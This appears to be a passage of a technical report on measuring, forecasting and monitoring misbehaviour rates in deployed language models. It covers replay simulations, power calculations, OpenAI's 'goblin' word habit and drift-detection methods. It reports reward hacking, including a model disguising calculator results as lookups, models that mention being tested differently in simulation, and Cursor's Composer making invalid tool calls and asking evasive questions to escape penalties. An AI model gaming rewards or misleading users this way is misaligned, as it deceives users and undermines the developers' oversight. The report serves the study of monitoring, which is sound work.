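| April 20, before the team saw the results | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| April 20, with both mistakes corrected | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The copying error alone was enough to reverse the first comparison. With GPT-5.2's rate copied as 74, assuming no change appeared to be off by more than a factor of four on fabricated facts, and the simulation seemed much more accurate there. Correcting the figure made the simulation the less accurate of the two in that category and changed the sign of the average over all 20 categories.

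The p-values come from a sign-flip test, which assumes that if neither method were better, the difference in each category would be equally likely to favor either one. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them give an average at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed one, so p = 24/512, or 0.047. This is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcome. With the forecasts they had at release, the simulation did not significantly beat either alternative.

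The hard prompts were also a fairly weak baseline. Williams and colleagues converted failure rates on these prompts into production rates by fitting a line for each category to data from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts for nonviolent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. Zero failures on a fixed set of prompts can mean either that a behavior has become rare or that it has disappeared.

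In the system card, OpenAI forecast at release what share of responses would be acceptable for each kind of disallowed content. For hate, the forecast was 99.9799%, or about 20 violations per 100,000 responses. Compared with the card's figures for GPT-5.2, the forecasts implied that violation rates would fall in eight of the 11 categories. Williams and colleagues later measured rises in eight, and the forecast and measured directions matched in only four.

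Part of this disagreement comes from the reference figures. GPT-5.2's rate for hate is 27 per 100,000 in the card and 18 in the later paper, so either the sample or the labeling changed in between. When compared with the paper's rates for GPT-5.2 instead, the card's forecasts have the right direction in six of the 11 categories. The production rates in the paper are higher than the card's estimates in ten of the 11 categories, although OpenAI expected them to be lower because other safeguards work alongside the model's training.

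### Separating the environment from the conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separate the two by running the new model on prefixes from its own traffic after release, which gives r(5.4 → 5.4). The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

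The first factor compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new prefixes, so it shows the effect of changed conversations. The second compares simulated and real responses to the new model's own traffic, so it shows the effect of the environment.

GPT-5.1 is a clear example. The table gives rates per 100,000, and its middle column is the simulated GPT-5.1 rate, apparently from GPT-5.1's own conversations, which the paper uses as the starting point for predicting GPT-5.2.

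| Category | GPT-5.1 on GPT-5 prefixes (forecast) | GPT-5.1 on its own prefixes | GPT-5.1 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 20.2 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Harassment | 38.6 | 34.2 | 70.4 |

Both forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, but for different reasons. The hate forecast missed because the mix of requests changed, and the simulation matches production almost perfectly once it uses the right conversations. For harassment, using the right conversations makes the estimate slightly worse, and the simulated model misbehaves half as often as the real one in the same situations.

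The two factors multiply, so they can also cancel. If old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will still be exactly right. The accurate prediction for lying about tools is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, unless both factors were close to one.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment, as with calculator hacking. Tools are a likely cause, along with the software that generated the responses, because real browsers time out and real files change, which may happen less often in a replay. A reply to the forum version of Williams and colleagues' announcement suggests that such surprises prompt models to mention being tested, which would explain why they do so less often in simulation than in real use. For coding agents, OpenAI has since tried using another model to simulate the tools' responses.

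Before release, a developer could try using the old model to correct for the environment's effect on the forecast. If simulated GPT-5.2 produces less harassment than real GPT-5.2, the forecast for GPT-5.4 may be too low by a similar factor. Applied to the published figures, this correction raises the harassment forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But it lowers the sexual content forecast from 92 to 81, further from the observed 110. Across the nine categories with the necessary figures, the correction brings four forecasts closer to the observed rates, moves four further away and leaves one unchanged, so the environment evidently doesn't affect every model in the same way.

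OpenAI reused the method for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased, as seen when GPT-5.4 responds to its own past traffic. Replaying a released model on its own conversations is therefore a null test of the simulation.

### How many responses a comparison needs

Even a perfectly realistic simulation needs enough responses to tell a change from luck. Suppose the old model hacks in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and a developer wants to know whether the candidate hacks twice as often. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test, and often aim for 80%. With separate samples of equal size, the number of responses needed from each model is

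n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 is the usual limit for the z-score, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of passing it. For rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the formula gives

n ≈ 7.84 · 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

This sample would contain about 24 hacks from the old model and 47 from the candidate. OpenAI's samples of about 200,000 are slightly too small. With samples of that size from both models, the chance of detecting the doubling would be about 73%.

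The sample size needed to detect a given proportional change is inversely proportional to the rate. The next table gives the approximate number of responses needed per model for other rates and changes.

| Old model's rate | Rise by half | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per 100,000 | 78,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 780,000 | 235,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 7.8 million | 2.4 million | 780,000 |
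| 1 in 10 million | 780 million | 235 million | 78 million |

These numbers are calculated as if responses were independent and the grader made no mistakes. If the grader instead catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags one in 10,000 responses without a hack, the measured rates become 19 and 28 per 100,000, and the sample needed rises to about 455,000 responses per model.

A simulation can recover some of this loss, because both models can respond to the same prefixes. If half of the old model's hacks occur on prefixes where the candidate also hacks, a developer with a perfect grader needs about 157,000 prefixes instead of 235,000. The developer must then run the old model through the simulation too, which takes extra compute but has the further benefit of putting both models in the same artificial environment. Checking the forecast after release still takes a full separate sample, because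 the conversations will be new.

### Why rare, severe behavior stays out of reach

Comparing two rates takes dozens of cases, while discovering that a behavior exists might take only one. The chance of seeing at least one case in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The chance of seeing a behavior at least once in a sample reaches 95% when the expected number of cases, np, is 3. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the method to public conversations and likewise gives a 95% chance that a sample of 100,000 will include a behavior with a rate of 3 per 100,000.

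OpenAI puts the limit for its own samples at about one in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that occurs once in 10 million responses would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a developer would need 30 million responses, and would then have to recognize a single strange response among them. If the developer needed ten examples, as OpenAI assumed for GPT-5.4, it would have to simulate about 200 million responses.

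A rate of one in 10 million is not negligible for a widely used product. A service that produces a billion responses a day would have 100 such failures daily. That may be tolerable if each failure is a slightly misleading answer, but not if each one helps someone plan an attack.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a simple classifier can pick out the 0.1% of conversations in which a failure is possible. A failure that occurs once in 10 million responses overall would occur once in 10,000 within that group, so 200,000 responses to those conversations would contain about 20 cases. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.001 gives the rate in all traffic.

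Sampling from a selected group of conversations works only if the developer can guess where the failure occurs. If half the cases come from conversations that the classifier labels harmless, and the developer samples none of those, the estimate will be half the true rate. An unexpected failure may occur only outside the selected group.

Replaying old conversations also cannot test a model in situations that have not yet occurred, however large or well targeted the sample. If a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old conversations contain no requests that depend on the tool and no results from it. A replay could therefore miss misuse that becomes common once users have the tool. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results when a model gains substantially new abilities, which is also when a developer knows least about what to expect. For these cases,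 OpenAI still uses tests designed to provoke particular failures, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

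## Goblins in ChatGPT's answers: a habit visible in word counts

Counting words can reveal some changes in a model's output without a simulation or a grader. OpenAI used this method to measure how successive ChatGPT models, from November 2025, mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to make one optional personality playful.

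### How OpenAI found the cause

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

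With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI looked at which personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language," accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

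(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, training on such a reward would make these words more common. The higher scores may not be due to the word itself, because a response that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

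Even a slight human preference for certain words may be enough to make a model overuse them. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked people to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts matched for length. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that a Llama model used more often after training that included human preferences. People chose that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

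### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without that prompt. If both rates triple, Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions stays the same, so Nerdy would still stand out in a breakdown by personality even though the habit had grown everywhere. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. Another reward that favored creatures in both kinds of sample could have had the same effect, and the post doesn't describe a training run without the Nerdy reward, which could have ruled this out.

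Habits can also pass from one model to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to imitate example responses, some of which come from earlier models. If the examples mention goblins, the new model learns to mention them too, before it receives any reward. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not estimate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from this data and how much from rewards.

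### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This changed w, the mix of inputs, but not h, the model's tendency on a given input (both as defined in the first section). If Nerdy users then received the same kind of responses as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% with no retraining.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, which complicates comparing it with GPT-5.4. A new model could use "goblin" almost three times as often as GPT-5.4 did in ordinary conversation and still only match GPT-5.4's total from before the change. OpenAI reports a further increase in GPT-5.5 even without Nerdy, but gives no figure in the text.

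For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. Filtering by word may not remove all the data that can pass on a habit. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model, told to be obsessed with cats, generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters.

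These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI instead added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* notes that Wired had reported on the instruction before OpenAI explained it. The instruction can reduce how often these words appear without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it and see how much of the habit remains.

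### Comparing one word in two models

A rise of 175% could reflect thousands of mentions or a handful. In an invented example, "goblin" appears in 40 of a million responses from an old model and 110 of a million from a new one. The ratio is 2.75, which is a rise of 175%. For a rare word, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

SE(ln ratio) ≈ √(1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers of responses that contain the word. Here it is 0.18, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.9 to 4.0. With 100,000 responses from each model, the counts would be 4 and 11 and the interval would run from 0.9 to 8.6, so the same 175% could be chance.

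If one count is zero, the ratio doesn't work. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a method from Monroe and colleagues (2008) that adds a small constant to every count. The paper then ranks words by z-score, which keeps a word with a large ratio but only a few uses from reaching the top of the list.

The size of the rise also depends on whether the rate is measured per response or per word. If the new model's responses are 50% longer, a 175% rise per response is only about 83% per word, provided no response uses the word more than once. The rate per response is the better guide to how many users will see the word "goblin", and the rate per word is the better guide to whether the model's style has changed. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) counts the documents that contain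 a word, so a document that repeats it 30 times counts once.

A raw count also includes goblins that belong in the answer, such as those in a reply about a fantasy game. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the conversation needs. It recommends reporting both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which its use is unwarranted. Measuring the unwarranted share again requires a person or a grader, who must judge the context. The overall share can also change with users' interests. People probably asked ChatGPT about goblins more often after the story reached the press, which would have raised the count for any model.

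### Searching thousands of words

OpenAI checked two words that a researcher had already noticed. A developer looking for tics that nobody has noticed must compare the whole vocabulary, which produces false discoveries. If the developer compares the frequencies of 20,000 words in two samples from the same unchanged model, about 1,000 words will appear to differ by chance at the usual z-score limit of 1.96.

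The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 5% risk by the number of tests. For 20,000 words, each word must have a p-value below 0.0000025, which means a z-score beyond about 4.7. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many real but moderate changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

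p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k / m

The developer then accepts the first k words. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the accepted words will be false discoveries. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate expressions in one sample and testing them in another. If the first sample yields 50 candidates, the developer has to correct for only 50 comparisons in the second, and the z-score limit falls to about 3.3.

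Juzek and Ward ran a search of this kind. They gave two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. Instruct has had further training, including on human preferences. Using a chi-square test on each word's frequency, they found 814 words that Instruct used significantly more often than Base. The most extreme was "nuanced," which rose by more than 8,000%, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. But 0.6 per million is roughly a single use in about two million words, so one more use would have halved the percentage.

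They do not mention correcting for the number of words tested, but chance cannot explain most of the list. Of the 814 words, 813 were also significantly more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Both comparisons use the same Instruct text, so a word that was frequent there by luck would be more likely to pass the second comparison too, but only about one in five chance findings should have passed it.

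The list includes "radar", an error that these corrections cannot fix. Its count rose by 2,590%, from roughly one use to 30 or more, which gives a z-score above 5 and passes even the Bonferroni limit. Juzek and Ward found that several of the abstracts were about radar and that Instruct had stayed on the subject while Base had not. Counting abstracts instead of uses would have reduced the problem, because the uses were clustered in a few abstracts.

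OpenAI's search for the responsible reward could also have turned up one that favored creatures by chance. The 76.2% figure matches 16 of 21 datasets. If that was the count, a reward with no preference about creatures would favor them in at least 16 datasets 1.3% of the time. Among 20 such rewards, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one did so. However, OpenAI already suspected the personality training because of the goblins in Nerdy traffic, so the 76.2% isn't the only evidence against this reward.

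### Length, format and embeddings

Developers can track other surface statistics in the same way, including response length, headings, bullet points and the number of tool calls. *LLMbench* (2026) reports that, for one prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 322 words in sentences averaging 20 words, and GPT-4o wrote 262 words in sentences averaging 26. Of the 285 different words in the two answers, 65 (22.8%) appeared in both. This overlap means little without a null test that compares two answers from the same model, since those would also differ.

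Embeddings can reveal changes that individual words don't. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, sort the embeddings of a baseline sample into clusters. They assign each later text to the nearest cluster and check whether the clusters' shares have changed. If P and Q are the old and new shares and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

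JSD = ½ Σ P · ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · ln(Q/M)

The divergence between two samples is zero when each cluster holds the same share of responses in both. With ten equal clusters, moving 1% of responses from one cluster to another gives a divergence of about 0.00025. Moving only 0.1% gives about 0.0000025, because a shift one-tenth the size gives a value one-hundredth the size. Two samples of 100,000 responses from an unchanged model would differ by about 0.00002 through chance alone, which hides the smaller shift. But 0.1% of each sample is 100 responses, and 100 extra uses of "goblin" would be easy to see in a word count. Embeddings are better suited to detecting broad changes in subject or tone.

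Word counts also don't identify the cause of a change. Gupta and colleagues, some of whom worked for the monitoring company Fiddler AI, describe a system that tracked what users typed into a design platform's search bar. The system's divergence measure rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The platform had changed how its software processed those queries.

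### What a word count misses

Counting words takes so little compute that it can be done on all traffic. A search for "goblin" also gives the same result on the same text every time, unlike a grader.

But a count detects only changes in the form of a model's output. A final report looks the same whether a program passed its tests legitimately or by special-casing them. Calculator hacking might have left a visible trace, since a developer could count browser calls that contain only numbers and arithmetic signs, but that count wouldn't show whether the model then presented the result as something it had looked up.

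Word counts also reveal a habit only if someone thinks to count the right words. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay written the week after OpenAI's post, argues that people noticed this habit only because it came down to a single noun. It predicts that most side effects of rewards, such as a change in how confident a model sounds, will be harder to find. It also suggests that rewards affect behavior outside their intended setting far more often than the known cases indicate. This is plausible, but we can't estimate the number of hidden cases from one conspicuous case.

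### Whether a harmless habit is reward hacking

Rogero includes the goblins in his survey of reward hacking, as an early result of complex feedback loops in training. They arguably belong there because OpenAI wanted a playful style and the model learned to raise its score by using a stock word. The habit's harmlessness doesn't rule this out, because the definition of reward hacking depends on what the designer intended.

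One argument against calling the habit reward hacking is that a goblin metaphor can be just what the Nerdy prompt asked for. The Nerdy reward also did not apply in ordinary conversations, so the model got none of it for mentioning goblins there. The habit fits this report's definition of reward hacking only within the Nerdy training, and only if the word raised the score without making the response more playful. Mentions of goblins elsewhere are better described as a side effect of the reward.

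The distinction affects what a developer should count in a hacking rate. Calculator hacking misleads users about where an answer came from, while an irrelevant mention of goblins at worst annoys them. If OpenAI had counted both as hacks, retiring the Nerdy personality would have lowered GPT-5.4's hacking rate without making the model more honest.

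## Weekly rates in the GPT-5 series: drift while the model stays the same

Measured rates can change from week to week even when nobody retrains the model. For example, goblin mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, although GPT-5.4 had not changed. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behavior they tracked, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between one model and the next.

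### What the weekly data show

Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded weeks with less than half the median number of responses, and GPT-5.4 because their data covered too little of its deployment. They expressed each change as a factor, so doubling and halving both count as twofold. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger.

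The published rates for disallowed content changed by a median of about 1.6-fold across nine categories and the two changes of model. Six of the 18 changes in rate were more than twofold.

Williams and colleagues warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison. A new system prompt can change the model's behavior overnight without changing its weights. People's use of ChatGPT also changes with the seasons, the news and the tools they can connect. The GPT-5 data cover August 7 to November 11, 2025, including the return to school in many countries, and the GPT-5.2 data cover December 11 to January 31, including the holidays.

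Some of the weekly variation must also be due to chance. GPT-5's roughly 200,000 conversations cover 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if they are evenly spread. A behavior with a rate of 35 per 100,000 would then appear about five times a week. Its count could easily rise by chance from three one week to seven the next, which would more than double the measured rate. Over the whole deployment it would appear about 70 times, so chance would affect its measured rate much less. If Williams and colleagues compared single weeks within a deployment but whole deployments between models, chance alone would make the variation within a deployment look larger. They plot error bars on the weekly rates but do not say how much of the variation is due to chance.

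They cite the result as a reason to replay only the most recent conversations when forecasting a new model's behavior. That advice is sensible if use really changes from week to week, but it would improve the forecast little if most of the variation is sampling noise.

### Comparing one week with another

Suppose a developer compares the old model's last week with the new model's first. With y₁ and y₂ hacks in the two weeks, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

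SE(ln ratio) ≈ √(1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + 2τ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rate's ordinary weekly variation, also on a logarithmic scale. The earlier formula for comparing word counts had only the first two terms, which cover sampling noise. Collecting more responses reduces those two terms but leaves τ as it was.

With a million responses a week and a rate of 35 per 100,000, each week has about 350 hacks. If the true rate doesn't vary from week to week (τ = 0), any ratio above 1.16 between two weeks' rates counts as a significant rise. If it usually varies by about 20% (τ = 0.2), ratios between 0.56 and 1.78 are ordinary. A developer who ignored this variation would find a "significant" difference between two identical models about 61% of the time. Averaging several weeks for each model helps if the weeks vary independently, but not if a school term or a new product feature raises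 the rate for months.

### Holding the rest constant

The most direct remedy is to run both models in the same weeks and assign users to them at random, as in an A/B test. A holiday then affects both groups, and most of its effect cancels out. This requires the developer to keep the old model in service until the comparison ends.

For a single model, a developer can rerun a fixed set of prefixes at intervals, with the same system prompt and tools. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language-model systems, recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one. It measures drift between versions t and t+1 as

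D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering or refusing. If the outcomes are "hack" and "no hack," D counts changes in both directions. In the first section's paired example, 25 of 100,000 inputs drew a hack only from the candidate and 10 only from the old model, so D is 35 per 100,000 while the net rise is 15. D therefore shows which responses to read, and the difference in rates shows whether the model got worse.

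An unchanged model can also give different responses to the same input. If it hacks with probability h on an input, two runs differ with probability 2h(1 − h), which is 50% when h is one half. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated runs of the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A team needs to measure this rate in its own tests before it can interpret D.

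If the developer wants to keep using live traffic, it can reweight the results to a constant mix of uses. It sorts conversations into types, measures the hacking rate pₖ for each type k, and applies the same shares Wₖ every week:

adjusted rate = Σ Wₖ · pₖ

Suppose requests for calculations make up 5% of traffic and produce 600 hacks per 100,000 responses, while all other requests produce 5 per 100,000. The overall rate is about 35. If calculations grow to 8% of traffic, the overall rate rises to about 53, even though the model behaves as before on each type of request. Reweighting to the original traffic shares keeps the adjusted rate at 35. But reweighting corrects only for shifts between the request types the developer has defined, so the adjusted rate will still change if people start asking for harder calculations.

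A developer that has kept its old responses can check whether a change of grader affected the rate by relabeling those responses with the new grader. Suppose January's rate was 35 with the old grader and February's is 50 with the new one. If January's rate is 48 with the new grader, most of the apparent rise came from the grader. OpenAI did this kind of rescoring when it recomputed GPT-5's figures for its difficult prompts.

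### Why weekly checks produce false alarms

A weekly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will eventually produce one. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm for three z-score limits.

| Limit on the z-score | False-alarm chance per check | One behavior, 10 weeks | One behavior, a year | 20 behaviors, a year |
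|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 5% | 40% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 13% | 94% |
| 4.1 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.2% | about 5% |

A team that tracked OpenAI's 20 behaviors with the usual limit of 1.96 would get about one false alarm a week. The last row applies the Bonferroni correction for 1,040 checks.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python package, simulates the problem. A chatbot hallucinates in 28% of conversations for 50 weeks, and the team wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 30%. Each week a grader labels 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. A fresh confidence interval each week gives false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50.

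### Control charts

Factories have long faced the same problem when sampling from a production line, and they use control charts to handle it. A control chart plots each week's result around a line at the normal level, with limits usually three standard deviations from that line. If the normal rate is 35 hacks per 100,000 responses and the team checks 100,000 responses a week, the standard deviation of the weekly count is 5.9, so the team investigates when it counts 53 hacks or more. Chance alone produces such a count about once in 300 weeks. A doubling to 70 hacks a week would almost always raise an alarm in the first week, but a rise of a quarter, to about 44, would take about ten weeks on average to raise one.

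A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, detects small lasting rises sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week the team updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the week's count, μ is the normal count and k is an allowance for noise. With μ = 35 and k = 3, an average week subtracts 3 from the total, which cannot fall below zero. If the true count rises to 44, an average week adds about 6. An alarm level of 30 would catch this rise in about six weeks, with fewer false alarms than the first chart.

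Both sets of figures assume that the true rate is constant until something goes wrong. If the rate normally varies by 20%, the standard deviation of the weekly count is 9.2 instead of 5.9, and the first chart's limit of 53 gives a false alarm about every 36 weeks. The developer should set the limits from the variation it has observed in normal weeks. It also has to choose those weeks carefully, because a baseline that already contains drift will make the limits too wide to detect it.

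### Tests that allow continual checking

A control chart will give a false alarm if the team uses it for long enough. Some newer tests limit the chance of ever giving one, however often the team checks the data.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that works like a series of bets. A baseline model and the current one get the same prompts, and the test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that their behavior differs. If it does not, wealth does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A team can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

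In a simple version, the test bets 40% of its wealth that when only one model hacks, it will be the candidate. It multiplies its wealth by 1.4 each time this is right and by 0.6 each time it is wrong. With the 25 and 10 hacks from the earlier example, wealth ends at

1.4²⁵ · 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 27

which is enough to conclude that the candidate hacks more. The published algorithm trains a small neural network on earlier responses to choose the next bet. It can also divide each result by a tolerance factor, so that a small, acceptable change does not trigger an alarm.

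Tests of this kind can also be too sensitive to changes that do no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore shifts in the inputs unless they make the model perform worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe and extend their rule. It raises an alarm when

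Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where U₀ is an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, ε is the rise the team will tolerate, and Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. The method makes Lₜ low enough to hold at every check simultaneously. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then no more than the combined chance that either bound fails.

A monitor of this type raised no false alarm in 50 weeks of the first glide simulation, but it was slow to detect a rise in the second. There, the hallucination rate began to climb after week 15, going from 28% to 63% over 30 weeks. The weekly confidence intervals first gave a false alarm in week 10, before the climb started, while the monitor did not give an alarm until week 38. The true rate passed the 30% threshold in week 18, but the average since launch did not pass it until week 25. The monitor then needed another 13 weeks of data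 to reach the confidence required for an alarm, and by then the weekly rate was about 55%.

The simulation also used a confidence level of only 70%, which allows up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. At 95%, the alarm would have come later or not at all. For a harmful behavior that people can check quickly, a developer may reasonably prefer a control chart that occasionally gives a false alarm.

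### Correcting many grader labels with a few human ones

These monitors detect changes in whatever the labels measure, so a change in the grader's accuracy can still trigger them. Prediction-powered inference, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the grader's rate. In the notation of this report, the estimate is

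p = η · q + (y − η · g)

The grader flags a share q of a large set of responses. People label a smaller random sample and find hacks in a share y of it. The grader flags a share g of that sample. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the grader.

Suppose the grader flags 6% of 100,000 responses. In a separate sample of 1,000, people find hacks in 4.5% and the grader flags 6.5%. With η = 1, the estimate is 6% + (4.5% − 6.5%) = 4%. The grader's bias cancels because it appears in both q and g. On average, the estimate is correct for any η chosen in advance, even with a poor grader, as long as the human labels are right.

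A better grader makes the estimate more precise. If the true rate is 4%, 1,000 human labels alone give a standard error of 0.62 percentage points. Adding a grader that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2.5% of other responses reduces this to 0.53 with η = 1 and to 0.43 with η = 0.6. Reaching 0.43 without the grader would take about 2,100 human labels.

This approach avoids a weakness of the correction in the first section, which relies on old measurements of sensitivity and specificity. If people label a new random sample every week and the grader starts flagging more innocent responses, those errors will also appear in the sample, and the correction will adjust for them. Zhang and colleagues combine these weekly estimates with bounds that hold at every check, so their false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the grader's accuracy. In their experiments, which included a language model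 graded by another model, the method detected harmful shifts sooner than human labels alone did.

The method barely helps measure very rare hacks. At a rate of 35 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 responses will usually contain none. Even with the best η and the invented grader from the first section, the standard error would be about 52 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate. People would have to read mostly flagged responses, plus a smaller random sample of unflagged ones to look for missed hacks.

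### When the weights change after release

So far, the model has stayed the same while its measured rate changed. But Cursor, which makes a programming tool, continually retrains its coding model on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the process. Daily Dose of DS, a publisher of online courses, dates the post to March 2026.

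Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version of its model, Composer. It turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and runs tests to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

At that pace, a weekly rate could average over more than 30 versions of the model. Comparing each version only with the one before could also miss a steady rise. If every update raised the hacking rate by 1%, each comparison would probably miss the change, but after 34 updates the rate would be 40% higher. A developer could guard against this by also comparing each version with one from a month earlier, on the same tasks.

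Jackson and colleagues report two reward hacks. In the first, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no penalty for failing those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

The second is harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code. A careful programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less often, and changed the reward.

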